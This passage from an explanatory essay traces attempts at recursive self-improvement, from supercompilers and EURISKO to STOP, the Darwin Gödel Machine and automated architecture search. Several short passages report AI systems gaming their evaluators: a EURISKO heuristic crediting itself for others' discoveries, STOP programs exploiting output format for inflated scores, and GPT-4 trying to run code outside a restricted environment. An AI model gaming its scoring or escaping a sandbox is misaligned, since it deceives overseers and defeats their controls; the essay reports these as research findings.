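Behind this lay a theory of evolution as a series of "metasystem transitions", in which a new level of control takes charge of an older one. Turchin and Joslyn list a sequence that starts with the control of movement, continues through reflexes and human thinking, and ends with culture, which they describe as the control of thinking. Turchin designed his programming language, Refal, so that a computer could make such transitions itself, as often as necessary. Applying a supercompiler to a supercompiler would be one such transition. *Profile of Valentin Turchin*, on the website of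 the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, predicted that a supercompiler for Java would make the internet "100 times smarter" on the same hardware.

Neither hope came true. Klimov (2012), who had helped build the Java supercompiler, admitted in *Supercompilation 40 years later* that the technique was still not in practical use. One reason is that the output can grow exponentially. When a program branches two ways, the supercompiler can process each branch separately, which duplicates all the code that follows. Ten such branches in a row could produce 1,024 copies of the rest of the program. Klimov concluded that a person has to guide the process and choose among the possible results.

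Supercompiling a supercompiler is even harder, because the outer supercompiler has to run the inner one symbolically while the inner one does the same with a third program. If each layer needs 100 steps to imitate one step of the layer below, one step of the third program takes 10,000. The inner supercompiler also keeps a growing record of earlier tasks, which it needs for folding. The outer one is likely to generalize this record, as it would any growing list, and so lose information it needs.

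The first supercompiler that could process itself came more than twenty years after the idea. In *A Self-Applicable Supercompiler*, Nemytykh, Pinchuk and Turchin (1996) credit three changes: they restricted the input to a simpler subset of Refal, reorganized driving, and let the supercompiler run a computation directly whenever it didn't need to be simulated. As with Mix, people made self-application possible by redesigning the program.

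### How much faster a program can get

Supercompilers have a mathematical limit as well as these practical ones. In 1994 Morten Sørensen proved that a standard form of supercompilation can speed up a program only by a constant factor, one that doesn't grow with the size of the input. The same limit applies to partial evaluation. Both are limited because the improved program still loops in much the same way as the original, and they can remove only a fixed number of steps from each pass through a loop.

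List reversal is an example of a speedup this rules out. The naive method reverses everything after the first item and then walks to the end of the result to attach that item, which takes about 500,000 steps for 1,000 items. Moving the items one by one onto a second list takes about 1,000 steps. The ratio is roughly 500 here and would be roughly 5,000 for a list ten times as long, so no constant bounds the speedup.

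*The Next 700 Program Transformers* (Hamilton, 2021) describes distillation, a method that can turn the slow version into the fast one. An ordinary supercompiler folds when two tasks look the same as written. Distillation supercompiles each task first and then compares the results, so it can match tasks that look different but loop in the same way. In the naive reversal, ordinary supercompilation can merge two walks along the list into one. Distillation does this every time the reversal calls itself, and the combined savings produce a different algorithm.

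Hamilton then repeats the construction. Level 1 is supercompilation, level 2 is distillation, and each later level compares programs that the level below has already transformed. For an input of size *n*, the maximum speed-up at level *k* is proportional to *n*^(*k*−1), so it is constant at level 1, proportional to *n* at level 2 and to *n*² at level 3. Hamilton also proves that the transformation finishes at every level. Earlier attempts to go beyond level 1 lacked a fully automatic procedure. One of them, by Valentin Turchin, relied on rules of thumb and might never finish.

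These theorems leave out one technique, which is to notice when a program computes the same thing twice and compute it only once. If every step of a computation needlessly runs the next step twice, 30 steps require about a billion calls. Removing the repetition reduces that to about 30, an exponential speed-up.

The limit also depends on the programming language. A participant in *"Supercompilation" vs. a "supercompiler"* (2008), an online discussion among people who build these tools, noted that a supercompiler for Refal can turn the slow list reversal into the fast one without distillation. Refal's unusual built-in pattern matching makes this possible.

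Hamilton's levels come close to a self-improving series. Each is built from the one below by the same rule, so a computer could build successive levels without help, and the maximum speed-up rises by a factor of *n* with each level. In practice, though, Hamilton finds few gains beyond level 2, because an optimizer can remove only the waste already in a program, and programmers hardly ever write code wasteful enough for level 3 to fix. The exponential speed-ups are just as rare in useful programs.

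A constant-factor limit wouldn't by itself prevent a supercompiler from getting faster every time it processed itself. But its running time can grow exponentially with the size of the program it is processing, so extra speed would let it handle only slightly larger programs, as with a superoptimizer.

### Programs that contain their own description

Zhang and colleagues argue that self-access is nevertheless the key to recursive self-improvement, provided it takes a strong enough form, which they call introspection. Their argument starts from programs that print their own source code. The following instruction is an example in plain English:

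Print the following twice, the second time in quotation marks: "Print the following twice, the second time in quotation marks:"

Anyone who obeys the instruction writes out all of it, including the quotation. The quoted words are used twice, once as instructions to carry out and once as text to copy, as in von Neumann's self-reproducing automaton.

Kleene's second recursion theorem extends this from printing to any other use. Let *f* be any procedure that takes a program and always returns a program. By the theorem, some program *e* behaves exactly like *f*(*e*). To prove it, let *d*(*u*) be the program that runs *u* on *u*'s own text and then runs whatever program comes out. Let *v* be a program that turns any *u* into *f*(*d*(*u*)). Then *d*(*v*) runs *v* on *v*'s own text, gets *f*(*d*(*v*)), and runs that. So *e* = *d*(*v*) behaves like *f*(*e*).

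If *f*(*x*) is "print *x*", then *e* prints itself. Zhang and colleagues choose an *f* that simulates a program for a limited number of steps, scores the result and writes a modified version. The theorem provides a program that does all this to itself. They conjecture that a system can keep modifying itself only if it starts with such an architecture, and they call this requirement the introspection threshold.

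They prove that a program of this kind can eventually turn itself into any other program. This is weaker than it sounds because the proof uses an evaluator that accepts every change and a modifier that goes through all possible texts until it reaches the right one. A program 1,000 bits long is one of about 10^301, and nothing in the procedure favours better programs over worse ones. They also prove that no evaluator can always decide correctly whether a change is an improvement, which follows from a generalization of Turing's result on the halting problem.

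In the other direction, they argue that introspection is necessary for any self-contained system that can work out and make any chosen change to itself, in any part. They reason that such a system could make the empty change, which alters nothing, only by writing out its entire source, so it must contain a full description of itself. This holds only if the system writes each new version from scratch. A program that can overwrite its own memory makes the empty change by doing nothing, and it can replace one part without being able to reproduce the others.

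Zhang and colleagues also review the evidence on language models and conclude that the models have only "quasi-introspection". Models can estimate fairly well which questions they will get right, but they are unreliable at finding their own errors. The evidence is mixed on whether they have any inside knowledge of themselves. One study found that a model predicted its own behavior better than a second model trained to predict the first. Another, covering 21 models, found no such advantage for judgments about language. A model also can't read its own weights, the numbers that determine what it does, because there are far too many to fit into the text it can process at once.

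This last obstacle is less serious than it sounds. A model that can run programs could use one to go through the weights piece by piece, just as a compiler doesn't need to process all of its source code at once. Understanding the results would be much harder, as Mix's first ten months suggest.

### Is self-access enough, and is it needed?

Zhang and colleagues informally claim that there is a critical level of self-modelling, at or above which every round brings "genuine capability gains". Self-applicable specializers are evidence against this version. Mix had its complete source code, simulated its own operation and used the results to write new programs, but its gains ended with cogen. This doesn't contradict the formal conjecture, which is only that introspection is required.

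They could reply that Mix was never above the threshold, because people had to give it its own source, and a system that receives its code from an operator isn't self-contained by their definition. But people could have used Kleene's method to build the source into Mix, and cogen would have come out the same. A developer can also give an AI access to its own weights simply by changing a file's permissions, so this part of the threshold depends on what people allow rather than on what the system can do.

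Mix would not have kept improving even with an evaluator. Cogen applied to mix produces cogen again, so even a perfect evaluator would have had no new program to select. Like a self-hosting compiler, Mix needed new rules from outside to improve further.

Self-access doesn't seem to be necessary either. People design AI systems without being able to read or rewrite their own brains. An AI could likewise write the code to train a new model, train it, compare the new model's test results with its own, and let the better model do the next round. It would never have to look at its own weights. The necessity proof doesn't cover this case, because it concerns systems that edit themselves, and this AI builds a successor instead. Good's original argument was also about designing machines rather than self-modification.

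The AI would need some description of what it was building. This could be a recipe of training code and data, which needn't be the one that produced the AI itself. Developers can easily give it such a recipe.

Self-access could still make improvement much cheaper. Suppose training a successor costs $100 million, while finding and editing the part of the model responsible for some weakness costs $10,000. For the price of one new model, an AI that understood its own weights could try 10,000 edits. If even a few worked, its gain ratio could be far higher than that of an AI that had to train each successor from scratch.

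## The competence of the improver: programs that rewrite their own methods

Self-hosting compilers and partial evaluators stop improving because they never produce new rules. Some other programs do, by changing their own methods of looking for improvements, testing the changes and keeping the ones that help. These programs are well suited to testing the usefulness threshold, because researchers have sometimes run the same loop with a weak improver and a strong one and compared the results.

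### Perry's self-optimizing solver

Mike Perry thought of a self-improving program in high school, around 1965, and made it the subject of his doctorate, which he received from the University of Colorado in 1984. He told the story in the magazine *Cryonics* (1999).

His program, written mostly in Lisp, treated every problem as a step-by-step search for a higher score. Each problem came with a starting object, a way of producing new objects, a way of putting them in finished form, and an evaluator that scored the result between 0 and 1. In the travelling salesman problem, which asks for the shortest route through a set of cities, the objects are routes and shorter ones score higher. At each step the solver used a mix of heuristics, or rules of thumb, to choose among possible changes. A smarter solver chose better changes, so its scores rose faster.

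A solver can also be scored. Perry defined a solver's "IQ" as its average score on a set of computer-generated problems, and asked the solver to find one with a higher IQ, starting from itself. The main run took about 90 minutes on a VAX computer. Perry then repeated the process with each improved solver. After two or three rounds, the solver could find no further improvement in the time allowed.

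The gains were real but small. On a travelling salesman problem outside the IQ test, the improved solver usually found a shorter route than the original in the same number of steps. But a step could take a different amount of time in each solver, and when Perry compared computing time, the improved solver was clearly better only if both started from a naive heuristic.

The programmer Hal Finney offered two explanations in a mailing-list post, *Mike Perry's work on self-improving AI* (Finney, 1999). One is that the solver reached a local optimum, a design that no small change improves, although a very different design would be better. The other is that the solver became more complicated as it became smarter, so each round gave it a harder program to improve. Finney proposed measuring this with an "intelligence gain", the increase in the program's intelligence from a change divided by the increase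 in its complexity.

Finney argued that self-improvement takes off only if the intelligence gain, the percentage increase in a program's intelligence divided by the percentage increase in its complexity, exceeds one. A change that makes a program 10 per cent smarter and 20 per cent more complicated has a gain of 0.5 and leaves it about 8 per cent less capable relative to its complexity. A change that makes it 50 per cent smarter and 25 per cent more complicated has a gain of 2 and leaves it 20 per cent more capable by the same measure. Finney added that the gain could fall below one at any later stage, so a program that had passed the threshold might still get stuck.

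This differs from the gain ratio *k*, which compares each round's improvement with the last, though a low intelligence gain would be one reason for a low *k*. It also assumes that a program must understand all of itself to improve any part. If the parts are separate enough to improve one at a time, total complexity matters much less. Finney gave no measurements of the solver's complexity, so his second explanation remains a guess.

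Yudkowsky replied the same day that a simple program's failure didn't need such a general explanation. He argued that the solver's few heuristics could achieve only a few improvements, after which it could only work faster, so a faster computer would have produced the same results sooner. Perry's account suggests otherwise. The solver stopped because it ran out of time, and Perry had a theoretical argument that with unlimited time it would approach the best possible solver. A faster computer should therefore have produced some further improvement, though perhaps very little.

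Perry himself came to think that self-improvement limits its own value. Suppose a solver called Pete improves itself for a day, and the result is a solver called Joe. If Joe and the original Pete both face a problem that takes a month, Pete can spend the first day turning itself into Joe and finish only a day late. This argument correctly limits Joe's head start to a day, but it doesn't limit the speed of improvement, since Pete could go through the same explosive self-improvement as Joe a day later.

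### EURISKO

The computer scientist Douglas Lenat had more success with EURISKO, which he built at Stanford in the late 1970s and early 1980s. It followed his earlier program AM, which explored mathematics by making small changes to definitions written in Lisp. One definition said that two lists are equal if their first items match and the remainders are equal. Removing the comparison of first items turns this into a test of whether two lists have the same length, which led AM to the idea of number. AM eventually stopped making interesting discoveries, and Lenat blamed its heuristics, which never changed.

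EURISKO could therefore apply heuristics to other heuristics, and even to themselves. For example, it started with a heuristic for investigating extreme cases and developed one for investigating cases close to the extremes. Lenat tried it on several subjects, including the design of computer chips. Its most famous results came in tournaments of the war game Traveller, in which players design a fleet of spaceships on a fixed budget. In 1981 EURISKO won with a swarm of slow, heavily armed ships that other players considered absurd. The organizers changed the rules for 1982, and it won again with a fleet that destroyed its own damaged ships so they wouldn't slow the rest.

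Lenat's account suggests that he did much of the evaluation himself. About every twelve hours of machine time, he went through the results, removed heuristics he thought were bad and rewarded ones he liked. He gave himself about 60 per cent of the credit for the first victory and EURISKO about 40 per cent, and said that neither could have won alone.

The automatic part of EURISKO's evaluator rated each heuristic partly on its discoveries. One new heuristic soon reached nearly the highest rating possible, and Lenat found that it did nothing except add its own name to the list of discoverers whenever another heuristic found something valuable. Heuristics could alter any of EURISKO's code, including any safeguard, so Lenat eventually protected a small part of the program from all changes.

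After its successes, EURISKO slowed down as AM had. Lenat's first diagnosis, published with John Seely Brown in 1984, was about the language a program uses to describe its ideas. AM had done well because small changes to short Lisp definitions often give another meaningful piece of mathematics. Heuristics took more code, and a small change to long code usually breaks it. Most of the work on EURISKO had gone into a new way of writing heuristics as many small labelled parts, so that a changed heuristic would usually still make sense.

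Lenat later concluded that both programs knew too little. In *On the Thresholds of Knowledge*, he and Edward Feigenbaum compared them to a campfire that goes out because it is too small and too far from the nearest trees. Programs learn at the edge of what they already know, they argued, so a program needs a large store of general knowledge before it can keep learning by itself. This is a usefulness threshold measured in knowledge. Lenat spent the rest of his career on Cyc, a project in which people entered millions of facts and rules by hand, but the program never took over most of its own learning.

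Cyc's failure counts somewhat against the diagnosis, although defenders can reply that Cyc still knew too little. Language models are better evidence for the diagnosis. They acquire general knowledge by training on text instead of having people type in facts, and they can propose sensible changes to ordinary code, which EURISKO could not do even with specially designed heuristics.

### Proof or experiment

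EURISKO could adopt a change that only later turned out to be bad. In 2003 the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber described the Gödel machine, a design that rules this out. It starts with axioms that describe its hardware, its code, its goal and what is known about its surroundings. While one part works on the machine's tasks, another searches through possible proofs. The machine rewrites itself only when it finds a proof that switching to a particular new program now has a higher expected utility than continuing to search.

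The comparison with further searching matters because it covers every better rewrite the machine might find later. If the proof succeeds, then on the machine's own assumptions, waiting for one of those would not have been worthwhile. The machine also needs no separate rule for judging changes to its proof search, or to the part that changes the proof search, because all changes must pass the same test.

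The guarantee doesn't help when the machine can't find a proof, and for most useful changes it probably can't. By Gödel's incompleteness theorem, some beneficial changes have no proof. The benefits of many others depend on facts that don't follow from the axioms. A Gödel machine could prove that one sorting routine always gives the same output as another in fewer steps. But if the machine contained a language model, the benefit of a new tool for running tests would depend on how the model was trained, and a tool that suits one setup may confuse the model in another, as Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Darwin Gödel Machine*.

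A program that rewrites itself only when it can prove the change is an improvement never gets worse by its own criteria, but it may never change at all. Practical systems test each change and measure the result, so they accept far more good changes but also some bad ones.

### The Self-Taught Optimizer

With language models, researchers could compare improvers directly by putting different models into the same loop. In *Self-Taught Optimizer (STOP)*, Zelikman, Lorch and colleagues (2023) began with a short program called the improver. It takes another program and a way of scoring it, prompts a language model for several better versions, and returns the one with the highest score. They then gave the improver its own code to improve, scoring each version by how well it improved programs for a test task.

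In the main test, each example is a string of ten bits, labelled by whether a hidden subset of the bits contains an odd number of 1s. Some labels are wrong, and the program has to predict the labels of new strings. The improver's average score on new examples rose over one to three rounds of self-improvement with GPT-4, but fell with GPT-3.5 and Mixtral, two weaker models.

GPT-3.5, one of the weaker models, proposed reasonable strategies, such as genetic algorithms, but its code was too simple or wrong. Some of its strategies replaced random pieces of text, with a small chance of damaging each line. A short program for the test task often still worked after this, but the improver didn't because it had more lines. Mixtral, another weaker model, mostly made small, harmless changes, such as better documentation, so its scores fell more slowly.

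GPT-3.5 started out ahead, scoring 65 per cent with the original improver compared with 61 for GPT-4, which tended to write more elaborate solutions that ran out of time. GPT-3.5 was therefore better at the task but worse at improving the method, so we can't predict from a single measure of capability which systems will be able to improve themselves.

GPT-4's best strategies were standard search methods. One improver kept the three best solutions so far and alternated between refining them and trying something new. Zelikman and colleagues tested one of the better improvers, unchanged, on five other tasks. It beat the original improver on all five. The gains ranged from 1.5 percentage points on an assignment problem to 54 points on a logic problem, where the score rose from 21.2 to 75.1 per cent. The model's prompts had never included the original task, which may be why the improvements carried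 over.

The models also found ways around the evaluator, as EURISKO's heuristics had. One program returned its predictions in an unexpected format and was scored as more than 1,000 per cent accurate. In a separate test, GPT-4 tried to run code outside a restricted environment in 0.42 per cent of 10,000 attempts, compared with 0.12 per cent for GPT-3.5. A better improver can also be better at finding flaws in its evaluator, so an improver that passes the usefulness threshold may later fall below it.

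### The Darwin Gödel Machine

STOP keeps one improver at a time, so a bad change can spoil every later round. The Darwin Gödel Machine keeps an archive of versions. Each version is a coding agent, which consists of a language model and a scaffold that lets it read, edit and run code. The system picks an agent from the archive, favouring those that have high scores and have produced few new agents. The agent studies records of its failures, proposes a new feature and writes it into its own code. The system then tests the new agent and adds it to the archive if it can still edit code.

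Zhang, Hu and colleagues started with one simple agent, built around Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and ran the loop for 80 rounds. On SWE-bench, which asks agents to fix real problems in Python projects, the best agent's score rose from 20.0 to 50.0 per cent, about the same as that of the best verified human-designed open-source agent. The run took two weeks and cost about $22,000. Among other changes, the agents began to replace specific pieces of text instead of whole files, and to make several attempts at a task and have a model choose the best one.

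On Polyglot, a set of programming exercises in several languages, the score rose from 14.0 to 38.0 per cent on the 50 tasks used during the search, but only from 14.2 to 30.7 per cent on the full benchmark. The gain on the full benchmark was nearly a third smaller, as expected when a search picks the highest of many noisy scores.

Two further experiments each removed one part of the machine. In one, the original agent made all the changes, so better agents never acted as improvers. Scores rose early and then tapered off. This is the best evidence in any of these systems that self-improvement made the improver better, since the experiment removed only the improver's own progress. The comparison was not quite even, because the reduced versions cost less than the full one, at about $10,000 each, presumably in part because the machine tests strong agents on more tasks.

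In the other experiment, the machine always modified the latest working agent instead of choosing from an archive, and it made very little progress on SWE-bench. With the archive, the line of agents that led to the final winner got worse at rounds 4 and 56 before improving again. In the 1999 discussion of Perry's solver, Yudkowsky argued that a system that can't recognize a local optimum and think its way out probably can't understand its own design, let alone improve it. The Darwin machine got past such points without needing to recognize that it was stuck, because it kept agents that weren't the best. However, people had designed the archive, and the agents couldn't change it.

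### What belongs to the scaffold and what to the model

The language model stayed fixed in both STOP and the Darwin machine, so all the gains came from changes to the scaffold. To test whether those gains depended on the particular model, Zhang, Hu and colleagues ran the first and the best SWE-bench agents with other models.

| Model | Score with first scaffold | Score with best scaffold |
|---|---|---|
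| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (used in the search) | 20.0% | 50.0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 19.0% | 59.5% |
| o3-mini | 23.0% | 33.0% |

The newer Claude did no better than the older one with the first scaffold, but scored 9.5 points higher with the evolved scaffold. The same code raised one model's score by 40.5 points and another's by 10, so the gains from the scaffold and the model depend on each other and can't simply be added. An improved scaffold can also remain useful when a better model arrives, so some of the progress carries over even though the loop can't produce the better model itself.

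Some apparent scaffold gains come from using the model more. An agent that tries a task five times and picks the best attempt will usually beat one that tries once, but it costs about five times as much to run. *Dalek* (2026) cites an experiment that compared automatically evolved scaffolds with simply letting the model make more attempts, on the same budget. The evolved scaffolds did not consistently do better, and their gains carried over poorly to new tasks.

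Cheap self-modification loops mostly rediscover known methods. *Gödel Agent* (2024) reports 30 rounds of self-modification on reading, mathematics and general-knowledge tests for about $15. The best strategies it found combined familiar techniques, such as asking the model the same question several times and taking the most common answer.

### Choosing parents and changing the test

Later systems tried to improve how the machine chooses which agents to develop. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026) notes that the best agent now will not necessarily produce the best descendants. An agent might reorganize its code in a way that makes it fail two more tasks today but makes the next ten changes much easier.

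The Huxley-Gödel Machine judges an agent partly by the performance of its whole family of descendants, which biologists call a clade. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) calls this measure "clade-level metaproductivity". If agent A solves 30 tasks but its descendants average 25, while agent B solves 25 and its descendants average 33, the machine would favor developing B. This is closer to what recursive self-improvement requires, because it rewards an agent's ability to produce improvements, which its own coding score may not reflect.

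*Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget* (2026) reports that the Huxley machine reached 56.7 per cent on a 60-task version of SWE-bench. It also lists the Self-Improving Coding Agent, which went from 17 to 53 per cent on a different selection of tasks. The two systems also used different models, so the scores don't show which method is better.

A fairer comparison appears in *Mendel Gödel Machine* (2026), which introduces a system that combines lessons from several agents' attempts instead of learning from one failure at a time. The Mendel and Huxley machines both used Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a small open model, and both started by solving 41 of the 60 tasks (68.3 per cent). With the same budget, the Huxley machine reached 44 tasks (73.3 per cent) and the Mendel machine 47 (78.3 per cent), a difference that could easily be luck.

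The Red Queen Gödel Machine also changes the evaluator. Zhang and colleagues, who proposed the introspection threshold, describe it as evolving agents and their evaluators together, in separate periods that keep the measurements stable. A test that gets harder can stay informative after agents have mastered the old one. It also makes progress harder to measure, because a score of 60 per cent in one period may represent more ability than 70 per cent in the previous one.

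Some systems can also edit the procedure that produces their changes. Hyperagents combine the agent that does the tasks and the agent that modifies it in one editable program. This lets the system change more of itself, but as Mix showed, more self-access doesn't by itself lead to better ideas.

### Where the gains shrink

Self-refinement is the simplest loop of this kind. A model writes an answer, criticizes it and revises it, without changing its method. This stops yielding gains within a few rounds. Models are unreliable at finding their own errors, and Zhang and colleagues note that revising without outside feedback can even make an answer worse. Asking a model to try again doesn't give it the information it needs to find an error it missed. Test results provide some of that information, which is one reason coding agents have kept improving for longer.

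Their gains also shrink. *Group-Evolving Agents* (2026), in which groups of agents share what they have learned, lists the changes that led to its best SWE-bench agent. The first four raised the score by an average of 13 percentage points (10, 10, 22 and 10), and the last three by an average of less than 3 (1, 5 and 2).

When a score has a maximum, gains must eventually shrink. An agent that solves 70 per cent of the tasks can gain at most 30 percentage points, however many rounds it has. *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint* (2026) states this as a theorem, but the limit applies to the score and not necessarily to the agent's ability. An agent stuck near 100 per cent on one benchmark might still be improving quickly on a harder one.

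The ratio of tasks solved to tasks failed allows for the ceiling on scores. The Darwin machine's ratio rose from 0.25 to 1, a fourfold improvement. The Mendel machine's rose from about 2.2 to 3.6, a factor of 1.7, and the Huxley machine's rose by a factor of 1.3 from the same start. So the smaller gains of 2026 are not just an effect of the ceiling. They may partly reflect shorter searches, since the Mendel and Huxley runs each created 24 new agents and the Darwin run created 80. But the newer runs also began with an agent that scored higher than the Darwin machine's best, so it probably had fewer obvious flaws to fix.

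*Audit the Scaffold* also makes a more important claim, that a system whose model weights stay frozen levels off at or below a ceiling that depends on the model, unless the scaffold keeps growing in ways that bring gains above some fixed minimum. The ceiling isn't absolute, because a scaffold can in principle contain any program, including one that trains a better model. But the model has to produce that program, and experiments so far have confined it to tools, prompts and ways of organizing work.

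Gains sometimes continue past the first round or two. AlphaSignal's *10 Layers of Self-Improving Harness Stack* reports that a system called Agentic Harness Engineering ("harness" is another word for scaffold) raised a score on a test of command-line tasks from 69.7 to 77.0 per cent over ten rounds with the same model. The average gain was still only 0.7 points a round.

### A threshold or a slope?

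STOP is weaker evidence for a sharp threshold than its averages suggest. On average, one model improved its own improver and two made theirs worse. But GPT-3.5, one of those two, gained at least 3 per cent in three of its 25 runs, so it could sometimes improve its improver, though not often enough to raise the average.

A gradual increase in competence can produce this kind of contrast. Suppose one model makes its improver 5 per cent worse on average in each round, and a slightly better model makes its own 5 per cent better. The results are hard to tell apart after one round, but after ten the first improver has lost 40 per cent of its ability and the second has gained 63 per cent. The change from harm to benefit is a real threshold, but a model can cross it without any special internal change.

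The rest of the system can also move the threshold. An archive, for example, protects a weak model from its own bad changes. Zelikman and colleagues thought a stronger scaffold and a larger budget might overcome some of the weaker models' limitations. By 2026 the small open model in the Mendel and Huxley experiments could improve its own scaffold, so a model no longer has to be among the strongest available to be a useful improver.

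Above the threshold, the evidence on how much competence matters is mixed. In *research loops*, Saponati ran several agents in the same loop, where they proposed changes and tested them in five-minute experiments. Newer models, from GPT-5.3 Codex to GPT-5.5, proposed more effective changes. This suggests that improvements continue to get better as the improver becomes more competent.

A 2026 study by Lin and colleagues found a much flatter relationship between a model's ability and its skill at improving scaffolds. *Harness Self-Evolution* summarizes the study as finding that writing useful updates and benefiting from them are separate abilities, and that neither reliably follows from how well a model does the tasks themselves. AlphaSignal reports that stronger and weaker models differed by at most 3.1 points as writers of updates, while the benefit varied much more with the model that used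 them. The relationship may be flatter for scaffolds because updating one often means writing down a lesson from a failure, which even a modest model can do, whereas designing a good experiment takes more skill.

Compounding depends more on how much a model's updates improve as the model improves than on the threshold for self-improvement. If a much better model writes updates that are only three points better, an agent that has just improved itself will find the next improvement only slightly more easily.

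## The limits of the search space: automated machine-learning search

An automated search can't find a design outside its search space, the set of candidates it can consider. However much the system running the search improves, its gains stop once it has found the best design in that set. Machine learning is a good field for measuring this limit because researchers have automated the same task, designing better learning systems, in search spaces that range from a few settings to any code a computer can run.

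### A network that designs networks

A neural network's architecture is the number of layers it has, what each layer computes and how the layers connect. People used to choose these by trial and error. Zoph and Le (2016), in *Neural Architecture Search with Reinforcement Learning*, used a second, smaller network, called the controller, to make these choices. For each layer of an image-recognition network, the controller chose the height and width of the filters that scan the image, the number of filters, and which earlier layers to take input from. The system then built the proposed network, trained it on 45,000 small images from the standard CIFAR-10 collection, and measured its accuracy on 5,000 others. Higher accuracy made the controller more likely to make similar choices again.

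The search trained 12,800 networks, 800 at a time on 800 graphics processors (GPUs). *Neural Architecture Search* (2023), a survey of the field, reports that this took two weeks. A single GPU would have needed about 31 years. The final network misclassified 3.65 per cent of the test pictures, compared with 3.74 per cent for the best human design of a similar kind, a difference of nine mistakes in 10,000 pictures. Another human design in the same comparison beat both, at 3.46 per cent.

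Even the nine-picture difference was partly due to human work. The controller's own best design had an error rate of 4.47 per cent, and Zoph and Le reduced it to 3.65 per cent by adding 40 filters to every layer.

Each layer had 64 options, from four filter heights, four widths and four filter counts, so the search space contained about 10^27 possible 15-layer networks, before counting the ways to connect the layers. But all of them were stacks of image filters, a design that people had spent decades developing. The controller couldn't produce a new kind of layer or a new way of training.

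The controller learned to make better proposals, which is type II learning in Good's sense. But the networks it designed only classified pictures, so a better network did not help with the next round of design. The controller also did not redesign itself; people had fixed its size, training method and training settings.

### Random search does nearly as well

Within two years, other researchers had reduced the compute needed for such searches from thousands of GPU-days to a few. Li and Talwalkar (2019), in *Random Search and Reproducibility for Neural Architecture Search*, then tested how much the search strategy contributed. They picked architectures at random from the search space of DARTS, a leading method.

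One of their two tests was predicting the next word of a text. The search filled in a small unit with eight positions, choosing for each position one earlier position to take input from and one of four mathematical functions. That allows about 2.6 billion designs. Their simplest method started training random designs, stopped the worst three-quarters early, gave the rest four times as much training, and repeated this. It evaluated just over 300 designs in two GPU-days.

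The table gives each result as perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely words the network is choosing between, so lower is better.

| Design | Perplexity |
|---|---|
| Human design | 57.3 |
| The same human design with automatically tuned settings | 56.3 |
| ENAS, an earlier search method (as published) | 56.3 |
| ENAS (when other researchers retrained its design) | 58.6 |
| DARTS | 55.7 |
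| Random search with early stopping | 56.4 |
| Random search with shared weights | 55.5 |
| A newer human design | 54.4 |

The second random method saves time by training one set of weights that all the candidates share. It beat every automated method in the table, although its score worsened to 56.5 when Li and Talwalkar repeated it with different random numbers. On CIFAR-10, random search with early stopping had an error rate of 2.85 per cent, against 2.89 for ENAS. DARTS did slightly better than random search with early stopping on both tests.

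Earlier papers had made random search look much worse because they tested so few random designs. The ENAS paper compared its method with one random design, and the DARTS paper used eight for the word-prediction test. The best of eight random designs has an 8 per cent chance of being in the top 1 per cent of the space, compared with 95 per cent for the best of 300. In this space, designs in the top 1 per cent were evidently almost as good as any that the more sophisticated methods found.

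Later replications had similar results. In 2020 Antoine Yang, Pedro Esperança and Fabio Carlucci compared eight search methods on five image datasets and found that many barely beat the average of randomly drawn designs. The training method for the final network mattered more than the design the search had picked.

If a random design from the space is already nearly as good as the best one, most of the performance comes from how people defined the space. They decided which operations to allow, how to combine them into a unit, and how to stack copies of that unit into a network. A much more capable controller would have gained almost nothing. So *k* can be close to zero even for a highly capable improver, because the space contains nothing much better to find, and measuring the improver's ability won't reveal this.

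### Wider spaces

The obvious remedy is a wider search space. Over the next few years, researchers at Google widened theirs by using smaller and smaller building blocks. They also replaced the controller with evolution, which keeps a population of candidates, copies the better ones with random changes, and discards the old or weak ones.

In 2019 David So, Chen Liang and Quoc Le applied evolutionary search to the Transformer, the architecture behind modern language models, and included the human-designed version in the starting population. At one size, the resulting Evolved Transformer translated as well as the original with 37.6 per cent fewer weights.

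AutoML-Zero, which Esteban Real and colleagues presented in 2020, went to the other extreme by searching over whole learning programs built from basic mathematical operations, starting with empty ones. The evolutionary search rediscovered a two-layer neural network along with backpropagation, the standard training method, which people had worked out decades earlier. It also found a few newer techniques, such as averaging a network's weights during training. But it worked only on small tasks, because good programs in this space can be as rare as one in a trillion. Even at the top speed of 10,000 programs a second, a single processor core would take about three years to find one by chance.

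For Primer (2021), So and colleagues started from the Transformer again, but used evolutionary search to change the individual operations in its code. Most of the benefit came from two simple changes, one of which was squaring the output of ReLU, a standard function. For a language model with 500 million weights, Primer needed about a quarter as much training compute as the Transformer to reach the same quality.

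This is a far larger gain than nine pictures in 10,000, and in principle it feeds back into the search, because a search that trains small language models could test up to four times as many candidates if each trained four times as fast. But the next search would start with the squared ReLU already in place and would have to find something else just as good. Such candidates are so rare that testing four times as many would not guarantee finding one.

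The Lion optimizer (2023) came from the same kind of search. An optimizer is the rule that adjusts a network's weights after each batch of training examples. Adam, the most common one, adjusts the step size for each weight according to how much its recent corrections have varied. Xiangning Chen and colleagues represented such rules as short programs and started the evolutionary search from a version of Adam. Lion calculates only whether each weight should go up or down, then moves them all by the same amount. It needs less memory than Adam and cut the computation needed to train one image model by up to four-fifths, but on language models it performed only about as well as Adam or slightly better. Google used it for part of its search advertising system.

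Chen and colleagues tried two million random programs, and the best was clearly worse than the version of Adam they had started from. So the finding about random search does not carry over to wide spaces, where the search method matters a great deal. People also contributed by choosing the starting program and cleaning up the result. The evolved code had many steps that made no difference, which Chen and colleagues removed by hand to get Lion.

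### Optimizers that train themselves

A learned optimizer replaces the rule for updating weights with a small neural network. For each weight in the network being trained, it takes in information such as recent corrections and computes how much to change the weight. It learns its own weights over many training jobs. Because a learned optimizer is itself a neural network, it can train its own successor, which makes it one of the most direct tests of whether improvements compound.

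In *Tasks, stability, architecture, and compute* (2020), researchers at Google trained an optimizer on a large collection of tasks, then used it to train a new learned optimizer from scratch. They likened this to a self-hosting compiler.

The comparison with a self-hosting compiler is apt, though not exact. The compiler's gains stop completely after one round, whereas a better optimizer can still give its successor better weights. But if the successor has the same architecture and practises on the same tasks, a better optimizer can only bring it closer to the best weights possible for it, or get it there sooner. A single generation also provides only one gain, which isn't enough to show whether gains compound. The experiment did show that a learned optimizer can be good enough to train a successor at all, which concerns the usefulness threshold.

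*Training Learned Optimizers with Randomly Initialized Learned Optimizers* (2021) went further and removed the hand-designed optimizer entirely. It started with a group of nearly useless learned optimizers with random weights, and had them update their own weights while they trained models on the target tasks.

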